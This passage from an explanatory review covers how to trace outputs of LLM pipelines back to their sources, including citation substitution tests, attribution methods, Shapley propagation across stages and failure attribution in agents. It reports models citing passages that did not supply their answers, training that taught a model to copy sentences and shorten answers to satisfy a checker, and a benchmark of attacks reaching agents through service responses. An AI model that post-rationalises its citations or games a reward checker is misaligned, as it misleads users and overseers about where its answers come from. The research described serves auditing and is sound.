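The rates rise with the size of the change. When the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the 7-billion model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases and the 14-billion model in 8.5%. With changes of 18 to 40 years, which the table uses, the rates were 8.2% and 13.3%. With changes of 120 to 200 years, they were 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting a wildly implausible date is reasonable, so Abbas and colleagues describe the rate as resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the smallest change the closest approximation to a test of where answers come from.

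Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 5.4% to 12.6%. The number of retrieved passages made no detectable difference.

An early version of the test roughly doubled some of the rates because the researchers had mistakenly changed the text of the passages but not the titles. If a passage is titled "2016 Summer Olympics" and its text gives the year as 2029, a model can still read 2016 in the title, and the test would wrongly classify that answer as coming from memory. After the researchers corrected the titles and discarded questions that revealed the value, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

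In 140 records, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the altered value and the value it had memorized, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Asked when the last season of "Jersey Shore" aired, it gave the altered year, 2029, and added that the dates looked too high and might be an error. These answers fit neither category, but Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages because they report the altered value. Without them, the model's rate would rise from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three people judged a sample of this model's answers without seeing the labels, and they disagreed with the labels mostly over such cases. But a policyholder would learn more from such an answer than from one that gave either value without mentioning the conflict.

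The test covers only claims with a suitable number, and 19% to 24% of the records were undecidable. Even with better editing, it cannot show whether the model used the passage or its memory to answer the original prompt, because the two agreed and either might have been enough. The altered prompt makes them disagree and shows which one the model follows in that case. A model that follows the altered clause may still have relied on memory for the original prompt, and a model that doesn't follow it may have used the original clause.

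Qwen2.5-7B's substitution rate of 8.2% falls within the range of the planting results, but this is a coincidence. The planting test measures how the model chooses a citation, while the substitution test measures where it gets a fact. A model could take every fact from the right passage and still cite whichever passage shares the most words with its answer.

### Why entailment checkers fail

Abbas and colleagues tested whether an entailment checker could identify claims that a model had drawn from memory, without asking every question again. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing gives 0.5. The checker scored between 0.45 and 0.55 on the six models, and three other checkers did little better.

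The researchers attribute this to the structure of the problem. A model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement will pass it. For ordinary, unaltered passages, this argument is sound and needs no experiment. If clause 12 provides for payments of up to 5,000 euros, even a perfect check will pass the citation, wherever the model got the number.

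But the experiment does not show this, because the researchers had altered the passages. The cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims that the 7-billion-parameter model made from memory, but for 96.5% of the cited claims it took from the passages. A reader could therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly by comparing the numbers, yet the checker gave the claims from memory a higher average entailment score, 0.329 against 0.214. It failed to detect the changed numbers, so it would also be a poor test of whether dates and sums are correct. A better checker could fix this problem, but it still could not detect post-rationalisation in normal use.

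### Attributing an answer to passages

An engineer can calculate how much each passage contributed to the answer instead of relying on the model's citations. The simplest method is occlusion, applied to passages instead of words. ContextCite removes many random combinations of passages or sentences and fits a linear formula to the answer's probability, much as LIME does for words.

These methods have trouble when the model already knows what a passage says. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage that correctly states that a certain command works in an older version of pandas, a programming library. If the model knows this from training, removing the passage hardly changes the answer, so the passage gets a low score, just as an irrelevant passage would.

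Trinh and colleagues compared each method's ranking of text segments before and after fine-tuning added the same knowledge to a model's weights. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the method. They conclude that the attributions are unfaithful, because a segment that supports an answer should keep its score regardless of what the model has learned.

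As with other attributions, whether a passage's score is right depends on what the score is meant to measure. A low score for a redundant passage is right if it measures whether the answer would change without that passage, but misleading if it is meant to show which passages contain the evidence. Trinh and colleagues want a method that identifies the passages containing the evidence and also distinguishes knowledge in the prompt from knowledge in the weights. None of the four methods they adapted could reliably do so.

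In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that each number or name in an answer should get its own attribution, because a sentence with several facts may need evidence from several places. For every token in the retrieved text, their method stores a vector representing the words before it. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored vectors most similar to the one for the words before that token. Each of these neighbours counts as a prediction of the token that followed it in the retrieved text, and the method uses Shapley values to divide the credit for a correct prediction among them.

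The method improved token-level attribution accuracy by 11% to 23% over earlier methods. But the votes come from a simple stand-in for the language model, and the method never tests the language model's output without a passage. If a passage contains "up to 5,000 euros" in a similar context, the method can credit that passage for the "5,000" in the answer even if the number came from the model's training data.

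Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods on the claims from their substitution test. The scores below are averages over the six models:

| What the method examines | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Predictions for the disputed value, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| Probability of the whole sentence, with and without the passages | 0.67–0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating passages | 0.59–0.67 |
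| Whether a passage entails the claim | 0.51 |

Measuring the probability of the disputed value works better than measuring that of the whole sentence, because most of the other words carry no information about the value's source. Suppose the model gives "5,000" a probability of 0.95 after it receives the clauses. If the probability was 0.60 beforehand, the model had probably learned the number in training. If it was 0.01, the clause probably supplied the number. With only the 0.95, the engineer could not tell the two cases apart. For five of the six models, measurements taken with the passages present were indistinguishable from guessing.

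Even the best method detects only whether a model can produce an answer from memory, not whether it did so in a given case. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the values without any passages, but in 191 of these cases it followed the altered passage. A monitor that treated all 220 as answers from memory would therefore be mostly wrong.

Whether flagging suspicious citations is worthwhile depends on the costs. If missing a claim from memory costs c times as much as a false alarm, and a share p of the flags are right, flagging pays when

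p · c > 1 − p, which means p > 1 / (1 + c).

If a false flag is as bad as a missed claim, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right. The best model reached 45%, so flagging did more harm than good on every model. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls to 25%. With that weighting, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 32% for the 14-billion-parameter model, but by at most 7% for the others.

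### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the internal components that make the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model add a citation. They asked it simple questions, each once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. For a question about Uganda's capital, the relevant document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the irrelevant one is a similar sentence about something else.

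They then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into the other. The model's preference for citing is its score for an opening square bracket minus its score for a full stop after the answer. The effect of a patch is

(patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant),

where each term is that preference in the named run. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one, and a patch raises the latter to 1, the effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The copied state has restored half of the difference.

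The decision involved many components, but an early step stood out. The model adds information to its representation of "Uganda" in the document and passes this information to the word "Uganda" in the question. Changing the internal state at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question's text was identical in both runs. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most important states. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may use a process parallel to producing the answer, in which it cites the document because the document and question mention the same thing.

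This would explain why planted words attract citations, but the experiment's design favours such a finding. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so a matching name always indicated a relevant document. Testing the model on a document about Uganda that does not mention its capital would show whether it also checks for the fact. The researchers studied one model with one document at a time and did not trace how it produces the answer, so the claim that the two processes are separate is a hypothesis.

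The components influence how often the model cites documents. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with little effect on the answers, and weakening a related set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. The same approach gave far less control over which documents the model cited. On questions that required several documents, it raised the share of answers citing exactly the right ones only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

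Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, studied two Llama models that wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. They measured the size of the updates made by the feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with stored knowledge, as the model wrote each citation number. The updates were larger for correct citations than for incorrect ones, although one might expect a correct citation to draw little on stored knowledge. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model uses this knowledge to confirm the content of the documents.

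The labels record only whether the cited document supports the sentence. A model that produces a fact from memory and then finds a document that agrees would also show strong recall and a correct citation. The result gives no reason to treat recall from memory as a warning of incorrect citations, but it does not show how many of the correct ones are post-rationalised.

### What training rewards

Developers train search agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that meet some standard, here a correct final answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether this also improves citations. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with three agents that other researchers had trained from it, giving all four models the same passages:

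| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was reliably better than the original model in the planting test. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. It also prevented the agents from running their own searches, which their developers had trained them to do. The result is still unsurprising, because an agent receives the full reward for a correct answer even if it cites the wrong passage.

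Rewarding support for the answer can make answers less complete. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes training in which a checker rewarded answers whose sentences were supported by the passages. The model learned to write less and to copy sentences, which the checker rarely rejected. On ASQA, Qwen3.5-9B's average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected answers it contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. A copied sentence probably did come from its passage, so this training may make citations more faithful while making the answers worse.

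Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would discourage citing by word matching, but a model could avoid the penalty by continuing to answer from memory and choosing its supporting passages more carefully. To discourage that too, developers would have to change facts in the passages during training and check whether the answers change with them. They would also have to decide whether to penalise or reward a model that notices a false date and objects to it.

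## Tracing an output back through the whole chain

The policyholder's question is about the whole claims pipeline, but a citation test checks only one stage. Joining separate explanations of each stage can give her a false answer, even if each explanation is faithful.

### Why explanations of single stages do not combine

Suppose the policy also covers floods. If the letter had described a stream bursting its banks instead of a pipe bursting, the language model would have assigned the label "flood". The word "pipe" therefore explains why the label was "escape of water" and not "flood". The label explains the approval, because the rule would have referred a "slow leak" to a person. The insurer would have approved a flood claim too, so joining the two explanations wrongly suggests that it approved this claim because of the word "pipe". Both explanations are right, but the first compares the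 label with "flood" and the second compares it with "slow leak".

Numerical scores can cause the same mistake. Suppose an extra stage gives the letter a fraud score of 0.25, of which "weekend" contributes 0.20. If the next stage refers only claims that score above 0.5, "weekend" accounts for most of the score but has no effect on the decision. In another letter, a word that adds only 0.02 could change the decision by raising the score from 0.49 to 0.51.

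In *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) study a requirement that a model credit any work its output depends on significantly, such as a document in a retrieval database. They prove that a model can meet this requirement for every token it predicts and still violate it for the text as a whole.

### The generalised rescale rule

If the stages pass on numbers, an engineer can start with the final output and pass the credit backwards. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, do this with a generalised rescale rule, which compares the real input with a baseline. The credit for input j of a stage is

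ψⱼ = Σₘ φⱼₘ · Cₘ / Δₘ,

where m runs over the numbers that the stage passes on. Δₘ is the change in number m between the baseline and the real input, φⱼₘ is the part of that change due to input j, and Cₘ is the credit that the later stages gave to number m. If Δₘ is zero, the term counts as zero.

The contributions φ can come from different methods for different kinds of model, as long as they add up to Δₘ. The shares φⱼₘ / Δₘ then add up to 1, so the total credit stays the same as it is passed back through the chain.

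In an example chain, the first stage computes s = 0.6a + 0.4b and the second computes y = max(0, s − 0.3). Both inputs, a and b, are 0 in the baseline and 1 in the case to be explained.

| Inputs set to 1 | s | y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| a and b | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The second stage gives s a credit of 0.7. Input a contributed 0.6 of the 1.0 change in s and input b contributed 0.4, so the rule assigns 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 to a and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to b. The exact Shapley values, which average over the two orders in which the inputs can change, are 0.45 for a and 0.25 for b. Input a adds 0.3 if it changes first and 0.6 if it changes second, while input b adds 0.1 if first and 0.4 if second.

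Both pairs add up to 0.70. They differ because the rule treats the second stage as a straight line from 0 to 0.7, which does not reflect that a alone clears the threshold by much more than b alone. An engineer who merged the two formulas into one stage and calculated exact Shapley values would get 0.45 and 0.25. The explanation therefore depends on how she divides the same computation into stages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee "implementation invariance", the property that rules out this dependence.

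The error is larger when inputs cancel. Suppose s = a − b and y = max(0, s), and both inputs again go from 0 to 1. s ends where it began, so the rule gives both inputs zero credit. But a alone would have raised y to 1, and b prevented this. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 for a and −0.5 for b.

### Tests on mixed pipelines

Chen and colleagues' method, DeepSHAP, averages its results over many baselines because a single baseline can distort them. When the only baseline was an all-black image, dark pixels got little credit because they barely differed from it. The choice of baselines also changes the question being answered. A 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death depended heavily on his age and sex when he was compared with the general population, but his physical activity mattered much more when he was compared with other older men.

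One test used a pipeline in which a neural network extracted features from images of handwritten digits and a set of decision trees recognised the zeros. The researchers hid the 10% of pixels with the highest positive or negative credit and measured how the prediction changed. DeepSHAP did better than Kernel SHAP and LIME, and about as well as IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. It was about ten times as fast as the other methods, which have to rerun the whole pipeline many times.

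In another test, the last stage was the formula for a model's error, so the attributions showed which inputs made its predictions worse. The researchers took a model that predicts deaths and converted people's weights from kilograms to pounds in part of its test data. The attributions showed that weight was causing errors for people who had died. The problem was not clearly visible for survivors, because the model treated a higher weight as protective, which made it more confident in the right answer. DeepSHAP was about a hundred times as fast as the sampling methods in this test.

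These are removal tests, so they share the problems of out-of-distribution inputs and redundancy. The tests support using the method as a fast approximation for finding faults. Chen and colleagues also recommend this use, but for high-stakes decisions they suggest computing exact values or using an interpretable model where possible.

### Explaining a credit decision without sharing models

The rule lets companies that own different stages explain an output together without sharing their models. Chen and colleagues simulated a bank that receives a fraud score and a credit score from two suppliers and combines them with its own data about an applicant. The bank first explains its own model and sends each supplier the attribution for that supplier's score. Each supplier divides this attribution among its own inputs and sends the result back. The companies must agree on the same set of baselines.

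The bank's own explanation listed the two scores as extremely important, but an applicant would learn very little from that. The combined explanation traced the fraud score largely to the age of her oldest account, and the credit score to the time since she last fell behind on payments. In removal tests on a home-equity loan data set, the combined attributions were competitive with the best methods that have access to every model.

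All three models were the researchers' own, so the test does not show whether real suppliers would cooperate or calculate honestly. A supplier could attribute a sensitive factor's effect to a harmless one without changing the sum, and the bank could not detect this without access to the supplier's model. In a case like CK's, where the court saw signs that a credit agency had misdescribed its own scoring, the combined explanation would be no more accurate than the agency's part of it.

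### Lists, text and tool calls

The rule divides by the change in a number, so it does not work at most interfaces of the claims pipeline. Clause 17 cannot be subtracted from clause 12, and a written reason has no baseline to subtract. The retriever's similarity scores are numbers, but the language model receives only the text of the two best clauses, and that text stays the same whether clause 17 scores 0.78 or 0.50.

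An engineer can instead treat the pipeline as one function, delete words from the letter and rerun everything. This works with any kind of stage, but it takes many runs and does not show which stage caused an error. Rerunning is also a problem when the pipeline calls outside tools, because a weather service may give a different answer an hour later and a payment tool would send money every time.

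*Tokengeist* (2026) traces a reply back step by step, first finding the earlier turns of the conversation that it depended on, then the turns that those depended on. In a single pass with Qwen2.5-7B, removing sources and recording the drop in the reply's probability found 41.6% of the sources, while a search for similar text found 59.3%. The removal method probably found fewer because its fitted formula gives most sources a score near zero. Later turns also often repeat earlier ones, which may have contributed.

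The same words can affect a model differently depending on where they appear to come from. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers moved wrong claims, unchanged, from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user or tool. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An explanation that mentions only the content of a message would leave out the effect of its apparent source.

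### Replacing a stage's output with a correct one

When the final output is wrong, the engineer usually wants to know which stage to repair. She can replace one stage's output with the correct one and rerun the later stages. Take the earlier case in which the retriever misses clause 12 and returns only clause 17:

| What the engineer replaces | Clauses the model receives | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
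| Nothing | 17 | Slow leak | Refer to a person |
| The retrieved clauses | 12 and 17 | Escape of water | Approve |
| The label | 17 | Escape of water | Approve |

Either replacement corrects the decision. Researchers who study failures of agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, often using tools, usually settle such cases by convention. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction, with the steps before it unchanged, would have led to success. By this convention, the decisive error here is the retrieval.

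A successful replacement does not prove that repairing the stage would be enough. Suppose the language model would have chosen "slow leak" even with both clauses. Correcting the clauses would then not help, and the label would be the decisive error. But an engineer who improves only the language model may find that it still fails because it does not receive clause 12.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe ChainSWE, a benchmark that measures inherited mistakes by replacing a coding agent's earlier work with a correct version of the software. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each attempt started from a correct version, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier work. Pakhomov and Nijkamp attribute 48% of the later failures to what the agents had inherited.

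The result also depends on what the engineer keeps fixed. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) planted errors in systems that search for evidence in several rounds. In 51 failures, the error was in the second round. Repairing one round and keeping the others fixed identified that round in 30 cases. Letting the system redo everything after the repair identified it in only 14% of cases, perhaps because the new run took a different path for unrelated reasons. A language model identified it in 25 cases from the recorded runs alone. The difference between 30 and 25 could easily be chance (p = 0.33), so the study does not show that running the repair works better than reading the record.

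### Checking that a rerun reproduces the failure

Replacement tests rely on the rerun matching the original when the engineer changes nothing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. They saved 24 intermediate states, restored copies of each and continued the runs with a fixed program instead of a language model. Each saved state's digital fingerprint matched the original. Yet the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

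The saved states did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Five copies of the same state always matched each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. After the researchers restored the position too, every run matched the original.

The final results were the same in all these runs, so the experiment does not show how often this problem leads to false blame. But it supports rerunning the failed case unchanged before testing any repair. If the claims pipeline changes its decision in 20 of 100 unchanged reruns, one successful rerun after a repair is weak evidence. Several of the methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed execute their repairs, but none has a reported measurement of how often unchanged reruns agree with the original.

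### Finding unstable components without correct answers

To replace an intermediate output, somebody has to supply a correct one. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) avoids this with metamorphic relations, which specify how a component's outputs on an original and an altered input should be related. For example, adding fog to a photo should not make an object detector report new objects. In the claims pipeline, replacing words in the letter with synonyms should change neither the retrieved clauses nor the label.

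The method records every component's output before and after the change. It counts the system as failing if any component breaks a relation. The Failure Contribution score of component i is then

FCᵢ = (tests in which component i broke a relation) / (tests in which any component did).

Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 rewritten letters, and at least one component breaks a relation in 100 of them. The retriever does so in 60 of those 100, the language model in 90, and both in 50. The retriever's score is therefore 0.6, and the language model's is 0.9.

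Chowdhury and D'Souza warn against assuming that the first component to break a relation is at fault, because an earlier one may have passed on a subtle error that its own relations did not cover. Their score does not solve this problem. In 50 of the language model's 90 violations, the retriever had given it different clauses, and changing the label may have been the right response. To find out, the engineer would have to give the model the rewritten letter with the original clauses. The score is useful for deciding where to look first, but it measures how often a component is unstable, not how often it caused a failure. A component that is consistently wrong would score zero.

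Failure counts also depend on the choice of test cases. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks on AI agents in a safety benchmark and found that 84.9% had reached the agent through the response of an online service. The benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the tasks, so the high share does not by itself show a weakness in how agents treat such responses. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the researchers could not tell whether the route made any difference.

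### Misread evidence or a bad decision

Even after locating the faulty stage, the engineer may not know what to repair. The language model may have missed that the pipe burst, or it may have understood this and still chosen the wrong label. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, separated these cases in models that choose an agent's next action from a list without writing any reasoning. For each of 19,663 situations, they asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying. The table gives the results for Jev, a fast commercial model, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model used for comparison.

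| Outcome | Jev | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All facts right, action right | 66.0% | 84.4% |
| All facts right, action wrong | 17.3% | 9.9% |
| Some fact wrong, action right | 10.4% | 4.0% |
| Some fact wrong, action wrong | 6.4% | 1.7% |

For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the model had answered every factual question correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that these models usually read the situation correctly when they choose a wrong action. But we should expect a high share when models rarely get a fact wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol still chose the wrong action much more often when it misread a fact, in about 30% of situations where it had one fact wrong compared with 10.5% where it had them all right.

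The questions can also miss a fact that matters. Suppose the engineer asks whether a pipe burst and whether the claim is under 1,000 euros. Two letters may have the same answers to both questions, but one concerns a house that had stood empty for months, which the policy excludes. If the model wrongly approves that claim, it may have overlooked a fact she never asked about. Li and colleagues therefore require the questions to meet the condition

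⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅,

where G(s) is the set of correct actions in situation s, and the intersection covers all situations with the same factual answers. At least one action must be correct in all of them.

On artificial tasks that met this condition, some models could answer every question and choose perfectly from a list of the facts. When they had to do both from the full record, their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points. A program that combined the models' own factual answers into an action was right 96% to 100% of the time. This is strong evidence that these models had the necessary facts but failed to combine them.

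In more realistic situations, giving the models the correct factual answers improved accuracy by at most 7 points for all but two systems. In a simulation of household tasks, telling Jev the next intermediate goal helped more (16 points) than any set of facts (at most 5). Lacking the measured facts was evidently not the models' main problem, so a wrong action after correct answers does not by itself show that the final decision step is at fault.

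### How accurately current methods find the decisive step

Many methods look for the decisive error by having a language model read the record of a failed run. Their results are reported as agent accuracy, the share of failures in which the method names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share in which it finds the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is coarser, because an agent may act many times in one run.

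When researchers introduced the Who&When benchmark in 2025, the best automated method found the right agent in 53.5% of failures and the right step in 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, report better results on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and its successor, Who&When Pro. These are the figures for their own method:

| Runs | Origin of the error | Right agent | Right step |
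|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted systems | Natural | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Who&When, automatically built systems | Natural | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Planted | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Planted | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Planted | 65.4% | 65.4% |

BLADE estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, then judges whether that step used them properly. In one failed run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart, but the next agent read the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the answer to its source would lead to the program, which made no mistake. BLADE had the best or joint best step accuracy of eight methods on every set of runs. Knowing only which steps were connected had mixed effects on accuracy, while adding the judgements about their use raised it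 by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, though the two kinds of run also differ in other ways. *ReCast* (2026) explains that Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed, so the correct answers rest on an intervention. But Guo and colleagues found that the system's own log of instructions gave the answer away in 636 of 811 runs, because the planted step was the only one that did not match it. They removed the log before testing.

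Experts labelled the failures in the original Who&When, so agreement with those labels partly measures plausibility. A method could agree with the experts and still name a step whose correction would not have saved the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished record is not enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They would accept a method that only reads records if researchers had first checked its verdicts against executed interventions on representative cases. Because the right step is found in only 31% to 54% of natural failures, such a verdict is best treated for now as a suggestion to test.

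### Crediting training examples through a pipeline

A mistake may also come from the data used to train a stage. In *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022) calculate how much each training record contributes to a model's accuracy or fairness. This is harder in a pipeline because programs combine and filter the original records before training. If an insurer adds information about repair firms to its past claims, one wrong entry for a firm can affect hundreds of training examples.

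The DataScope system uses formulas to track which source records each training example depends on. For example, a₁ + a₂ · a₃ means that a training example exists if the data contain record 1, or both record 2 and record 3. Computing exact Shapley values would normally require retraining the model on an enormous number of subsets. DataScope replaces the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new case based on the most similar training examples and makes the calculation much faster. DataScope was up to 10,000 times as fast as methods based on random sampling, and at least as good at finding faulty data.

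However, the scores describe the stand-in, and the real model may depend on different examples. The scores also cover only the data the engineer supplies, so if a frozen encoder learned to confuse leaks with burst pipes before the insurer obtained it, DataScope cannot trace the error to the encoder's own training data.

### A claimed limit for long pipelines

Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, claims that some pipelines defeat every attribution method. The theorem concerns pipelines with k stages, each of which retrieves documents and writes a claim. If each stage post-rationalises with probability e, there is supposedly a pipeline for which any method has an expected error of at least

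1 − (1 − e)ᵏ.

With e = 0.1, this gives 0.19 for two stages, 0.41 for five and 0.65 for ten.

The proof uses a pipeline in which every stage has two generators, one that uses the retrieved documents and one that uses only the model's memory. Each stage picks the second with probability e. On the chosen inputs, both generators produce the same claims equally often, so the output does not reveal which one wrote it. The proof also assumes that the model's internal states do not reveal this, and that each stage chooses independently of the others.

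This probability can change considerably if the stages are not independent. A model may answer from memory at every stage on subjects it has learned well, and use the documents at every stage on other subjects. If all five stages rely on memory in the same 10% of cases, the probability that at least one does so is 0.10, compared with 0.41 under independence.

The proof also does not match the theorem, because Guo defines the error as the fraction of the attribution that is wrong but then calculates the probability that at least one stage is wrong. In the constructed pipeline, a method that always credits the documents would be wrong about 10% of stages on average, regardless of the number of stages. The argument supports the claim that a longer explanation is more likely to contain at least one mistake, but not that a larger share of it must be wrong.

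The proof's treatment of interventions is also incomplete. Removing a document would not change the claims in this pipeline, but a substitution test like that of Abbas and colleagues could change them. A false date in the document would change only the claims based on it. To learn what happened in a particular run, she would have to make each stage repeat its random choice, which she could do by restoring the random sequence.

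In the thesis, Guo describes the theorem as a worst case and accepts that ordinary pipelines may allow much better attribution. Yet Guo also applies the figure of 0.41 to a hypothetical five-stage assistant for regulatory questions and concludes that that figure is too high for a defensible audit. The theorem gives no reason to expect such an assistant to behave like the constructed pipeline.
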